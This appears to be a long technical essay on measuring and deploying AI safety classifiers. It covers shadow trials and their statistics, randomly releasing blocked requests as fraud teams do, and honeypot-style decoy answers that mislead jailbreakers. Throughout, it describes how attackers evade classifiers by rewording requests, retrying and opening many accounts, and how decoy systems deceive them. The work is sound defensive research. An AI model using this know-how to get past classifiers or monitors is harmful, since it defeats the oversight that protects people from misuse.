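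Counting the violations among the other 9,995,000 exchanges is much harder. Let r be the miss rate, here the share of unflagged exchanges that are violations. The chance that n randomly chosen unflagged exchanges contain no violations is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. So if reviewers find no violations in n such exchanges, the provider can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3/n.

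Statisticians call this the rule of three. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records match a description, uses a 90% version of the rule, with 2.303 in place of 3. A sample with no matches therefore can't rule out matches in the rest of the data.

To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, reviewers have to label 300,000 exchanges. The table shows what the provider would know if they found no violations at all:

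| Exchanges labelled | Reviewers' time | Upper bound on miss rate | Violations that could still be missed each day | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 13% |
| 30,000 | 1,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 60% |
| 300,000 | 10,000 hours | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 94% |

The last row represents about five years of work for one person, and even that would reveal little about very rare violations. If the classifier catches two attempts to make biological weapons a day, it could still miss another 100, so its recall could be as low as 2%. The bound also covers only the period the sample came from, and a new jailbreak could spread the following week.

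The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Alfano and colleagues tested three general-purpose language models as classifiers on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, and none flagged any sessions at the strictest setting. They calculated that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.12%, which would mean 12,000 false alarms a day on 10 million harmless daily exchanges.

A provider can reduce the labelling by focusing on exchanges that the current classifier blocks and the new one would allow, since misses matter most there. If the classifier with 5,000 flags replaces the one with 38,000, at least 33,000 exchanges a day will go from blocked to allowed. Reviewers could label 3,000 of these, and if none is a violation, the provider can be 95% confident that the change lets through fewer than 33 more violations a day. This figure excludes attacks that both classifiers miss.

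Misses are also likely to be more common just below the threshold. In a two-stage system with Anthropic's rates, about 545,000 exchanges a day would reach the second classifier and pass. Reviewers could draw more of their sample from this group, but they would still need some from the rest, because the probe may give a well-disguised attack a low score.

A language model could also do most of the labelling. If it wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless exchanges as violations, people will have about 300 false alarms to check in a sample of 300,000. Attacks that both the labelling model and the classifier miss are a bigger problem, because the 3/n bound assumes that the labels are right. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. This suggests using a labelling model that works differently from the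 classifier on trial.

### Why the results can flatter the classifier

The 0.05% is the share of all queries that were flagged, not the false positive rate, which counts only harmless queries. Anthropic's announcement nevertheless describes the figure as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". Because almost all queries are harmless, the false positive rate would be only slightly above 0.05% even if every flag were wrong.

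The larger mistake is to treat a low flag rate as a sign of accuracy, since a classifier that never flags anything has a flag rate of zero. Kramár and colleagues trained one of the standard designs they tested only on short prompts. It flagged none of the harmless prompts in a test set of very long ones, but it missed 88% of the attacks hidden in long prompts. In shadow mode, its record on long prompts would have looked perfect. To catch such misses, the provider can run known attacks of each length and type through the classifier offline and report the results for each group separately.

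A change in the flag rate is also ambiguous. If flags double overnight, a new jailbreak may be spreading, or a popular chemistry course may have started. Reviewers need to label a fresh sample to tell which.

Attackers also don't adapt to a classifier that never blocks them. During a shadow trial, someone whose request is flagged still gets an answer, so they have no reason to reword the request. Once the classifier starts blocking, the same person may try ten other versions. Recall is therefore likely to be lower after enforcement than in shadow mode.

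Replaying old attacks has the same problem. Alfano and colleagues ran the new probe on recordings of attacks that an automated attacker had made against their model. The share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker never received feedback from the probe, so, as they note, the test measures how many recorded attacks the probe catches, not how well it withstands an attacker who adapts. Even without adaptation, at least one successful attack went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours they tested.

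Rewording a request can make a probe much more likely to miss it. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed about 9% of short, direct requests for help with cyberattacks. When a language model rewrote such requests as part of a story, the probe missed 42%. A persistent attacker could also adjust the wording in response to the probe's verdicts, which the language model did not do.

When the provider starts enforcing on 1% of accounts, it can check whether users adapt to being blocked. Reviewers should read what blocked users send next, whether or not the classifier flags it. If many of these users get a harmful answer after a few more attempts, the shadow test overestimated how well the classifier would stop attacks. The provider can compare them with users still in shadow mode, whom the new classifier hasn't blocked.

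### Ending the trial

A shadow trial with no end date becomes a policy of not blocking. This happens easily in email security. The owner of an internet domain can publish a DMARC record asking other mail servers to reject, quarantine, or do nothing about messages that fail a check on whether they came from that domain. Owners are supposed to start with "do nothing" while they read reports on who is sending mail in their name, and then move to blocking.

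Many domain owners never move from monitoring to enforcement. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* found that only 46.9% of 458,467 popular domains with DMARC records fully enforced them in July 2026, slightly less than a month earlier. The most common record, which 58,064 domains shared word for word, specified no action and no address for reports, so those owners weren't even collecting the information that monitoring is meant to provide.

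A deadline seems to help. CISA's *BOD 18-01*, an order issued in October 2017, gave US government agencies 90 days to start monitoring and one year to start rejecting such messages, and required progress reports every 30 days. At the deadline, 74% of the 1,144 federal domains tracked by the security company Agari were rejecting them, according to SecurityWeek's *Email Security* (2018). Axios' *Many government agencies miss email security deadline* (2018) cites two sets of researchers who found that between a quarter and a half of agency domains had missed it. Even if half missed it, the agencies did slightly better than popular domains were doing almost eight years later. But the agencies were under orders, whereas an AI provider usually sets its own deadline and can quietly extend it.

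An AI provider may be tempted to do so because the costs of blocking are easier to see. Customers complain about false alarms, while the victims of a missed attack may never know that a model was involved. The provider should therefore write down the rules for ending the trial before it sees any results:

- an end date, perhaps four weeks away, and the name of the person who will decide;
- the most false alarms per day that it will accept, and how many labels it needs to estimate them;
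- a default that the classifier starts blocking on the end date if it meets the limits and nobody has made a decision;
- a requirement to drop or retrain a classifier that fails, with a new end date for any further trial.

The harm from extending the test is easy to estimate. In the example above, the new classifier flags about 1,500 real violations a day. If the old one already blocks 1,200 of those, each extra week lets through about 2,100 violations that the new classifier would have stopped. Once the labels show that the new classifier works, these count as harm the provider allowed. The provider can limit this harm by blocking the highest-scoring exchanges while it continues to measure the borderline ones.

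### Finding a live attack during the trial

Before the trial ends, the new classifier may flag a real attack that the old one is letting through. For example, a reviewer labelling flagged exchanges might find an account that has been getting working malware for three days. If the provider left the account alone to avoid disrupting the trial, it would be knowingly allowing an attack it had previously missed. It may also have a legal duty to act.

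To deal with the attack without ending the trial, the provider can suspend the account or let the new classifier block that one type of request, leaving everything else in shadow mode. To catch such attacks quickly, reviewers should look every day at exchanges that the new classifier scores highly but the old one passes, starting with the most dangerous subjects.

The provider also has to decide in advance how much evidence it needs before it steps in. For biological weapons, one confirmed exchange should be enough. For spam, it could wait until the end of a four-week trial, since a few more days of spam do little damage. Whenever it steps in, it should record the date and the accounts affected, because removing attackers during the trial leaves fewer violations to find and can make the classifier's precision look worse than it was.

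## Letting through a random share of blocked requests, as fraud teams do

After a classifier leaves shadow mode and starts blocking requests, a provider can still let a random share of flagged requests through to see what some of those users do with an answer. Fraud teams have used this method to learn what their declined payments were like. An AI provider can use the same statistics, but it gains less from them and its mistakes can do far more damage.

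### Selective labels

In the selective labels problem, a decision-maker sees an outcome only after saying yes. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives two examples. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial without committing another offence only if it grants bail.

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payment company Stripe, shows how much trouble this can cause. At the end of 2013, a team trains a model on payments from January to September and tests it on payments from October. It leaves out November and December because cardholders need time to notice and dispute fraudulent charges. The model does well, so the team starts blocking every payment that scores above 50 out of 100.

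A year later the team trains a new model in the same way on that year's payments, and it performs much worse. This is mainly because the first model spent the year blocking the fraud it recognised, so those payments never led to disputes and the second model could not learn from them. Fraudsters also adapt, but, according to Manapat, not enough to cause such a large drop.

In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk about Stripe's system, Senthil Nathan says that models trained this way would "forget" how to detect the missing fraud. Manapat says in the abstract of an earlier talk, which has the same title as his 2018 one, that the new model will be biased towards whatever fraud the old one tends to miss. If the company replaces the old model with the new one, the kinds of fraud that the old model caught can get through again.

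The company may not notice, because it measures accuracy on the cases it approved. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) simulated a lender that started with no examples of good borrowers from a group making up 15% of applicants. In one version, the lender approved 0.3% of that group over 12 rounds of lending and retraining. If it had started with sound data, it would have approved about 60%.

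The lender's model scored 0.799 on the applicants it approved but only 0.679 on an unbiased sample. The score is a standard measure of accuracy, the chance that the model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one. Retraining didn't help because the lender never collected the data needed to find the mistake.

### Releasing 5% of blocked payments

Manapat's first solution is to approve 5% of the payments that the model would block, chosen at random. He illustrates it with a million invented payments:

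| Score | Payments | Approved | Honest, among those approved | Fraudulent, among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 890,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Of the 5,000 released payments, 4,000 were fraudulent, so the model's precision is about 80%. Each released payment stands for 20 that scored above 50, so the model flagged about 80,000 frauds. It missed another 10,000 that scored below 50. Its recall is therefore 80,000 out of 90,000, or 0.89.

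If the company makes a separate random draw for each payment, then with this many payments the estimate of 80,000 should be within about 2,400 of the truth 95% of the time, which puts recall between 0.886 and 0.892.

To make this measurement, the company knowingly approved 4,000 frauds, so it stopped 76,000 of the 90,000, or 84%. It also let 1,000 honest customers complete purchases that it would otherwise have declined.

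The released payments can also correct the training data. In both the training and test data, the company leaves out the payments it blocked and gives each released payment the weight of 20 ordinary ones. The new model then learns from roughly the mix of payments that would exist if nobody had blocked anything.

### Release rates that fall as the score rises

Releasing the same 5% of payments at every blocked score is wasteful. If the model is accurate, a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so releasing it costs money and teaches the company little. A payment that scores 51 could easily be honest. Manapat therefore recommends releasing many payments just above the line, fewer at 60, fewer still at 80, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at 100. He suggests treating this as a budget. A risk team might knowingly let through $10,000 of fraud a month, and should spend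 most of that on payments where the model's predictions are least certain.

For each payment, the system looks up the release probability for that score and draws a random number to decide whether to release it. It then records the score, the probability, what it would normally have done and what it did. Each payment whose outcome the company sees gets a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability of approving it. The estimated number of frauds is the sum of these weights over all the frauds the company observed:

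estimated frauds = Σ 1/pᵢ

This is inverse-probability weighting. It works because a fraud with a one-in-five chance of release adds 5 to the total a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise, which averages out at 1. But the method requires every payment to have some chance of release. If the company never releases a payment that scores 100, its records contain no outcomes for such payments, and no weighting can make up for that.

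Manapat shows the calculation with a few payments:

| Payment | Score | Chance of approval | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | Honest | 1 |
| B | 45 | 100% | Fraudulent | 1 |
| C | Between 50 and 62 | 25% | Honest | 4 |
| D | 65 | 20% | Fraudulent | 5 |

The company can use these records to compare several blocking lines, including ones it has never tried:

| Block scores above | Precision | Recall |
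|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 out of 10 (60%) | 6 out of 6 (100%) |
| 50 | 5 out of 9 (56%) | 5 out of 6 (83%) |
| 62 | 5 out of 5 (100%) | 5 out of 6 (83%) |

In this tiny example, moving the line from 50 to 62 would stop the company from blocking honest customers like C without missing any more fraud. The company can test any number of new models on the same records, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares two.

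Large weights make the estimates unstable. When Manapat's team tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, the figures fluctuated. If the company releases one in 10,000 of the payments that score 100, each one released has a weight of 10,000, and the estimate changes sharply when that payment enters or leaves the window. A steeper curve saves money on obvious fraud but makes the estimates less stable.

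To see how far to trust an estimate, the company can draw a new random sample from its own records, allowing repeats, and recalculate the estimate. It can do this about 1,000 times and look at how widely the estimates vary.

### Exploration against exploitation

A company that releases some of the payments it suspects are fraudulent is exploring, because it accepts a loss now to make better decisions later. If it blocked them all, it would be exploiting what it has already learned.

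*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) is a research agenda from the travel site Booking.com. It describes the simplest form of exploration as a control group, a fixed percentage of transactions that the company always approves. This gives an unbiased sample, but the paper warns that the resulting fraud is costly. It suggests favouring transactions where the model is uncertain or the expected loss is low, which is close to Manapat's curve. It also warns that removing bias from the data usually makes a model's predictions more variable, so an unbiased model may detect less fraud than a slightly biased one.

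Sampling near the line also has a weakness, because it finds few of the cases where the model is confident and wrong. Chien and colleagues tested the opposite approach, which gives the applicants with the worst predicted outcomes the best chance of approval. In some simulations it corrected the lender's model slightly better than uniform release, and in others it did worse. For jailbreaks, this approach would mean releasing the requests that look most dangerous.

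Even uniform random release helps small groups slowly. If a wrongly refused group makes up 1% of refusals and the lender approves 1% of refusals at random, only one refusal in 10,000 will give the model an example from that group, and the model needs many examples before it changes.

How long to keep exploring depends partly on how much future rewards matter. Wei studied a simplified case in which every applicant has the same unknown chance of success. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the best policy is lenient at first, becomes stricter as evidence accumulates, and may eventually stop accepting anyone. If only the long-run average reward matters, the best policy always leaves some chance of acceptance. Wei assumes the chance of success never changes, but attackers do change their methods, so a company that has stopped exploring may need to start again.

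Insurers face a related choice when they decide which claims to investigate, and many pick the most suspicious ones. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulates an insurer that estimates how strongly two features of a claim, each between 0 and 1, predict fraud. The true weight of each feature is 1. The insurer starts with guesses of 2 and 1 for the weights and investigates 1,000 claims, one at a time.

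When the insurer always investigated the most suspicious claim, both features of that claim were always at their maximum. From such claims it could learn only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit them as well as 1 and 1, so the insurer settled on wrong values however many claims it investigated. When it chose claims at random, with more suspicious claims more likely to be picked, it saw a mixture of feature values and found the true weights. Revelas and colleagues haven't proved that random selection always works, but the simulation shows why more data of the same kind may not correct a model.

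An AI provider can apply this lesson without letting any blocked requests through. Investigating an insurance claim takes staff time but doesn't pay the fraudster, and reading a logged conversation likewise takes staff time but doesn't help an attacker. Reviewers who read only the highest-scoring conversations are making the insurer's mistake. They can correct it by choosing some of the conversations they read at random from all scores.

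### What Stripe says it does now

Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale*, a 2026 guide, describes a system that can do more than approve or block a payment. If a payment is risky, the system can show a puzzle that filters out bots or ask the customer's bank to confirm their identity. It estimates how each option would affect the chance of fraud, the chance of losing the sale and the cost, then picks the one with the highest expected profit. Stripe also runs experiments continuously, but the guide doesn't mention approving blocked payments at random.

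Stripe must still have some way of estimating how many of the payments it blocks are legitimate, because it says that it blocks fewer than 0.05% of legitimate payments, down from the 0.1% reported in its 2023 engineering post *How we built it*. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* says that businesses find this hard to measure. According to ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, a newsletter article based on Stripe's public statements, Stripe has developed its own techniques for estimating what would have happened to blocked payments. Random release may still be one of them, but Stripe hasn't said so publicly.

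### What an AI provider would gain

Random release works well for payments because cardholders dispute fraudulent charges, and fraud teams can use those disputes as labels. Some kinds of payment fraud aren't labelled this way. For example, criminals often test whether stolen card numbers work, and card networks don't label these tests, so Stripe had to develop its own way to label them.

Jailbreaks are more like card testing. Nobody files a dispute when a model helps a stranger write malware, and any damage may never be traced to the conversation. Even after releasing an answer, the provider would need a reviewer or another model to decide whether the request was a violation. They could usually decide just as well from the blocked request and an answer that the provider generated but withheld.

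This removes much of the reason for random release. A provider can estimate precision from a random sample of blocked requests and prevent "forgetting" by keeping labelled blocked requests in its training data. A payment company can't do the same, because a declined payment contains no proof of whether the customer owned the card.

Releasing blocked requests wouldn't let the provider measure its recall either. In Manapat's example, the company knew about the 10,000 missed frauds because cardholders disputed payments it had approved normally. An AI provider's misses are among millions of delivered answers that nobody has labelled, and releasing a few more answers doesn't help find them.

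Random release can show a provider what people do after they get a real answer. Suppose a classifier blocks 2,000 requests a day for fake product reviews, and the provider releases 1% of them, or 600 a month. Reviewers judge that 420 of the 600 are real violations, and see that 90 of the users go on to ask for hundreds more reviews of the same product. The provider can then estimate that about 15% of blocked requests, give or take 3 percentage points, come from people running a large operation. It couldn't have learned this from blocked requests alone, because most of these people would have started by asking for a single review. To learn it, the provider has helped write 420 sets of fake reviews.

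The method also needs a lot of violations to give a precise estimate. Suppose a provider blocks two genuine requests for help with biological weapons a day, or 730 a year, and releases 1% of them. It would give about seven people dangerous help each year, and its estimate of the yearly total would still be 730, give or take about 530. It would do better to have experts read all 730 requests.

### Losses that nobody can refund

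A fraudulent payment can't cost much more than its purchase price and some fees, so a company can budget for the fraud it lets through. If the average fraud costs $100, a budget of $10,000 a month covers about 100 of them. The company can also undo some of the damage. Stripe keeps monitoring payments after they go through, and if the same card turns up in a confirmed fraud elsewhere, Stripe can refund or reverse the earlier charge before the cardholder disputes it.

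A provider can't take back an answer. It can close the account, but the attacker may already have copied the text or posted it where thousands will find it. For the most dangerous subjects there is no upper limit on the damage, so releasing at most 100 answers a month doesn't cap the harm.

Losses from payment fraud are also easier to compensate. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the payment processor takes the money back from the shop. A company that released the payment on purpose could compensate the shop, because it knows which shop lost money and how much. An AI provider that lets an attack run usually won't know who the victims are.

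Chien and colleagues raise an ethical problem with random approval even in lending. A borrower who gets a loan by chance may take the offer as a sign that they can afford it, then default and ruin their credit record. But the borrower can at least turn the loan down, unlike the victim of a jailbreak that was let through.

### Retries

Attackers can also defeat random release by trying again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of release, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a release rate of 5%, an attacker who sends the same request 45 times has a 90% chance of getting an answer. Lower rates slow this down but don't stop it:

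| Release rate | Attempts for a 50% chance of an answer | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 |

A simple script could send 45 requests in a few minutes. Tax and colleagues note that a fraudster whose attempt is blocked is likely to keep modifying it until it works. Blocking an account after five flagged attempts would limit an attacker's chance of getting at least one request through to about 23% at a 5% release rate, or 5% at a 1% rate.

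Retries also make the statistics unreliable, because the weighting assumes that cases are independent. Manapat gives the example of a fraudster who tries the same card ten times in a row. He solves this by making one random draw per checkout session and approving or blocking every attempt in it. On an AI service, an attacker can open a new conversation, so the result of the draw has to apply beyond a single session.

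The provider could fix the draw for each prompt by computing it from the text and a secret key, so that an identical prompt always gets the same result. But an attacker can change a few words to get a new draw, unless the provider can recognise rewordings. A worse problem is that if the draw depends only on the text, a prompt that gets through once will get through for everyone who copies it.

It is safer to fix the result of the draw for each account. The provider computes it from the account's identifier and a secret key, which might place 5% of accounts in the release group for a month. Retrying a blocked request won't help the other 95%. An attacker in the release group could get an answer to every blocked request, so the provider should release only one answer per account and then return to blocking. It will still see the user's next question, which is often the most informative part,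 without having to answer it, but it won't see how a longer project would develop.

An attacker can get around this by opening more accounts. At a 5% rate, 45 accounts again give a 90% chance that at least one is in the release group. Stripe's 2026 guide mentions customers who sign up for thousands of free or discounted trials. Stripe also reports that AI start-ups offering free trials with self-service sign-up and direct API access see ten times as much attempted abuse as AI companies that sell to large businesses. A draw per account would give those start-ups the least protection.

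The provider could make the random draw per payment card or per organisation, or exclude accounts less than three months old. But attackers probably prefer new accounts, and excluding those accounts would set their release probability to zero. The results would then apply only to established customers, who may be mostly honest.

Even limiting each person to one account doesn't solve the problem if attackers cooperate. If the system lets through 5% of blocked requests and 1,000 members of a forum try the same blocked jailbreak, about 50 will get an answer, and any of them can share it with the other 950.

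Drawing per account also reduces how much the provider learns. If 600 released requests come from only 40 accounts, they are closer to 40 independent observations than to 600, so the margin of error should be wider. Limiting releases to one per account avoids this, but the provider then needs many more accounts.

### Where the method is defensible

Letting through a random share of blocked requests makes sense only where an answer does little damage even if the most dangerous person gets it and shares it. Violations also have to be common enough for a small sample to be useful, and the provider must need information that it can't learn from blocked requests and withheld answers.

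| Kind of request | Is random release defensible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spam and fake reviews | Yes, with a monthly limit | Common, and one more answer changes little |
| Security questions just above the blocking line | Yes, if they are low-risk | Most come from honest users, and similar information is often public |
| Working malware, or fraud aimed at a particular person | No | One answer can seriously harm someone |
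| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | No | Too rare to measure well, with no limit on the damage |
| Sexual material involving children | No | The answer is itself the harm |

The case for releasing a random share of requests is strongest for the low-risk cybersecurity requests that a safety margin like Anthropic's blocks. Releasing some of them would mostly help people who should have had an answer anyway, and the provider could learn from what those people do next whether the margin is too wide. The same argument doesn't work for the safety margin around biological weapons, where the harm from one mistake could outweigh the benefit of thousands of useful answers.

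A provider that uses the method should set a monthly limit on released answers for each subject and spread the releases over the month. If it reaches the limit by the 20th, the release probability is zero for the rest of the month, and its estimates cover only the first 20 days. It should also record the release probability for each draw, because it needs those probabilities to calculate the weights later.

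For the more dangerous subjects, a provider can randomise among responses that don't give the dangerous answer. Borrowing from Stripe's range of options, it could give some blocked users a plain refusal, send others to a less capable model, and ask others to verify their identity. What users do next may help the provider tell honest users from attackers. For example, a researcher is more likely than a criminal to complete an identity check, although some honest people will refuse for privacy reasons.

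Chien and colleagues also studied recourse, which means telling rejected applicants what they could change to be accepted. It would be a mistake for an AI provider to explain which wording gets past the classifier, but it can invite blocked users to apply for vetted access. Each successful application gives the provider a label for a request it wrongly blocked. Few attackers will apply, so the provider learns mainly about its false alarms and has to look elsewhere for evidence of what attackers want.

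## Honeypots and decoy answers

Computer-security teams learn what attackers want by setting up honeypots, which are machines or files that exist only so that intruders will attack them while someone watches. A decoy answer applies the same idea to a language model by letting attackers think they are getting what they want. A provider that uses decoys has to keep them from hurting other people and keep attackers from noticing them, as teams that ran network honeypots had to do.

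### Two early traps

In August 1986 an intruder got into computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. The staff noticed because the books in an accounting program didn't balance. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how Stoll and his colleagues let the man stay for nearly a year while they traced him. They recorded his keystrokes with printers attached to the incoming lines. This equipment was outside the computers, so he couldn't find it even with a system manager's privileges.

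Over ten months they watched him try about 450 other computers, most of them at military and defence-contractor sites, and get into more than 30. They limited the damage by hand. An alarm paged the operator when the intruder logged in, and the operator could disconnect him if he started deleting files. If he began downloading something sensitive, the operator could add noise to the line to make the connection seem faulty. The laboratory also warned most of the sites he attacked.

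The intruder's connections were too short for technicians to trace them to a single telephone in Germany. To keep him connected, the staff wrote fake memos about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile-defence programme, and left them where he would find them. He spent more than an hour reading them, long enough for the technicians to complete the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to a secretary who existed only in those files and asked for classified information, which was evidence of espionage.

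Stoll asks whether staying open made the laboratory a party to the attacks on other sites. He answers that the intruder had other ways into the same networks, and that shutting him out would have stopped the staff from seeing what he was doing. Few others were watching him; only five of the attacked sites contacted the laboratory about an attempted break-in. But before the staff detected him, the intruder had entered a computer that controlled a medical experiment, and Stoll believes he could have severely injured a patient.

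In January 1991 another intruder tried to get the password file from the machine that connected AT&T Bell Laboratories to the internet. In *An Evening with Berferd*, Cheswick describes sending the man a fake file and then imitating a slow, badly run computer by hand, deciding what each command should appear to do. When the intruder ordered the machine to erase all its files, Cheswick took it offline for a while and left a notice about a disk crash.

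Cheswick and his colleagues later built a "Jail", a closed-off area with believable files where they could log everything the intruder typed. In May the intruder used it to attack more than a hundred other sites. He didn't get into any of them, and the administrators of only three noticed. They asked Cheswick to keep the Jail open, but his management had him close it two days later.

He concluded that the Jail had not been worth the effort, because it was hard to make convincing and never quite secure. He had also hoped to waste more of the intruder's time than his own, but he admitted that in the long run he lost more time than the intruder did. He recommended instead using a disposable computer with real security holes and a second machine to record the traffic.

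### Containing a captured machine

The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, built networks of such machines, called honeynets, and designed them around two requirements. Data capture means secretly recording what the intruder does, and data control means limiting what the intruder can do to anyone else. A honeynet fails if it doesn't meet both, according to LinuxSecurity's *Know The Enemy*.

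The Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy* describes a gateway that controls intruders by limiting their outgoing connections. If the limit is ten an hour, an intruder can still download his tools, which shows the researchers how he works. But if he tries to scan a thousand other computers in an hour, the gateway blocks 990 of the attempts.

A limit of zero would protect outsiders best, but the intruder would soon notice that he couldn't reach the internet. *Know Your Enemy* therefore recommends enough containment to protect others, but not so much that researchers learn little. Ten connections are enough to break into one computer, so this kind of limit works better against mass attacks than targeted ones. Some early products had no limit. InformIT's *Honeynet Project* describes a commercial honeypot, ManTrap, that recorded intruders very well but couldn't stop them from using it to attack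 other systems.

Counting connections doesn't help much with a chatbot, because the harm is in the text and the first answer may contain everything the attacker needs. The provider therefore has to control the content of each answer. The method works better for AI agents, which act through tools. A provider could let a suspicious agent keep working but limit or simulate its access to the outside world.

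### How intruders recognise a trap

Cheswick removed the programs that list a computer's users and network connections because they would have exposed the Jail, but a computer without them also looks odd. Commercial honeypots can leave recognisable signatures, and according to InformIT's chapter, even moderately skilled attackers may spot them and move on.

Stoll's intruder disconnected whenever he saw that a system manager was logged in, and he searched the staff's email for signs that they had noticed him. The staff discussed him by telephone and planted false emails to reassure him. Cheswick's intruder was less careful. The people who built the Jail didn't find it convincing, but he seemed to accept its faults as part of a strange machine.

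A network honeypot has a great advantage over a decoy answer because it has no honest users. That removes most of the false alarms that make classifiers so hard to use. In slides for the 2003 Black Hat security conference, the Honeynet Project treats all traffic to or from a honeynet as suspect.

A provider could get the same advantage from a decoy server that imitates an AI service. For example, the provider could plant an API key that looks leaked but leads only to an isolated model. Hardly anyone would have an honest reason to use the key. But many of the thieves might only want free computing, and jailbreakers with paid accounts wouldn't need the key. To reach such jailbreakers, the provider would have to put decoys into the service that its honest customers use.

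### Decoys that draw out intent

*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* describes a way to do this over several turns of a conversation:

1. The system assigns the user's message to one of 13 sensitive topics and to a stage of activity, such as creating something or spreading it.
2. The protected model writes an answer, and a response filter rewrites any part that someone could act on, such as steps or quantities.
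3. A bait model adds a follow-up question that seems to offer progress but contains no instructions.
4. A judge model checks the user's messages for signs of dangerous intent.

Suppose a user asks about a famous poisoning. The system might summarise the case and then ask whether he is more interested in how the killer got the poison or how doctors detected it. A historian could choose either, but the evidence against the user grows if he keeps asking how to get the poison.

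The bait model is a version of Llama-3 8B, a small open model, trained on pairs of user messages and probing questions. The test used a set of multi-turn jailbreaks called MHJ and an attack method called ActorAttack. The system stopped 98.05% of the attacks, compared with 19.96% for GPT-4o's own defences. But the test set contained no harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would have scored 100%. The test also didn't include an attacker who knew about the bait.

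The preprint's measure of decoy quality has a flaw as well. It combines an attractiveness score, A, with a feasibility score, F:

combined score = 2AF / (A + F)

F is 0 if the reply is harmless and 1 if it amounts to a working recipe. A is 0 if the user clearly follows the bait and 1 if the user ignores or suspects it. Lower is better for both, and the system scored about 0.08 on each. But if a decoy contains a working recipe and the user clearly follows it, F is 1 and A is 0, so the combined score is 0, the best possible. A provider should therefore set a separate limit on F.

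*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The Threat Interceptor delays the reply and keeps it vague. The Misdirection Controller writes detailed, technical-sounding text that doesn't help the attacker. The Forensic Tracker records the conversation and identifies the attacker's strategy, and the System Harmonizer uses the other agents' output to decide how strongly to deceive the user.

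Researchers tested HoneyTrap on 100 attack conversations and 100 harmless ones, each three to ten turns long, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, all now old models. Judge models scored every reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful), and an attack counted as successful if any reply scored at least 4. On GPT-4, 5.7% of attacks succeeded with HoneyTrap, compared with 11.8% under the best of four other defences. HoneyTrap did worst on Llama 3.1, where 14% succeeded, compared with 22.2% under the best alternative.

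Li and colleagues also counted a conversation as misled if at least one reply scored exactly 2. By this measure, HoneyTrap misled attackers in 53% to 67% of conversations, depending on the model. The measure is weak because a conversation can count as both misled and successfully attacked, and because a defence that merely reminds the model to behave responsibly reached 21% to 32% on the same measure. A score of 2 therefore probably reflects vagueness as much as deception. The attacks came from a prepared set, so the test can't show whether a person would have believed the decoys.

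Even in the paper's "adaptive" test, the attackers didn't know about the decoys. Li and colleagues condensed each attack into a single elaborate prompt, and between 2% and 17% of these prompts succeeded, depending on the model and strategy.

HoneyTrap is also meant to waste attackers' resources, but the paper's estimates vary widely. Attackers used 39% to 62% more tokens than with other defences on GPT-3.5, and 19.8 times the computing resources overall. Each exchange takes 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, and the system handles 1.8 requests a second, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4 alone. Li and colleagues count the delay as a benefit because it slows attackers down. But the provider pays to generate every decoy, and an attacker who uses an automated script may not mind waiting. Like Cheswick, the provider could end up wasting more of its own resources than the attacker's.

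### Making a jailbroken answer less useful

A provider can also train the model to give useless answers when its safeguards fail. Simko and colleagues did this with pairs of answers to the same harmful request, one harmful and one a decoy. In one example, the decoy's first step for making malware is to tap the Ctrl key three times.

The training penalises both kinds of answer, so the model should still refuse if it can. An extra term makes it prefer the decoy if it does comply:

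loss = −log σ(β(s_decoy − s_harmful − m))

Here, s is the average log-probability per token that the model gives an answer, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The margin m sets how much more likely the decoy should be than the harmful answer, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the decoy becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer.

Simko and colleagues added this training to two existing defences and tested the resulting models with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The attacker was another language model that learned by trial and error which prompts earned high scores from an automated grader. With the simpler defence, adding the training lowered the attacker's average success rate across graders from 78.6% to 59.9% on Llama-3 8B and from 74% to 53% on Qwen-3 8B. With the other defence, which disrupts the internal activations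 linked to harmful content, the rate fell from 72.8% to 55.1% on Qwen but rose from 47.4% to 54.6% on Llama.

These success rates count decoys that fool the graders, so they don't show how many answers would help an attacker. Simko and colleagues checked this by giving 1,000 answers of each kind to several graders:

| Grader | Harmful answers flagged | Decoys flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 96.2% | 90.6% |
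| JailJudge | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| StrongREJECT | 93.9% | 84.3% |
| WildGuard | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| A reasoning model told to look for usable instructions | 78.2% | 36.1% |

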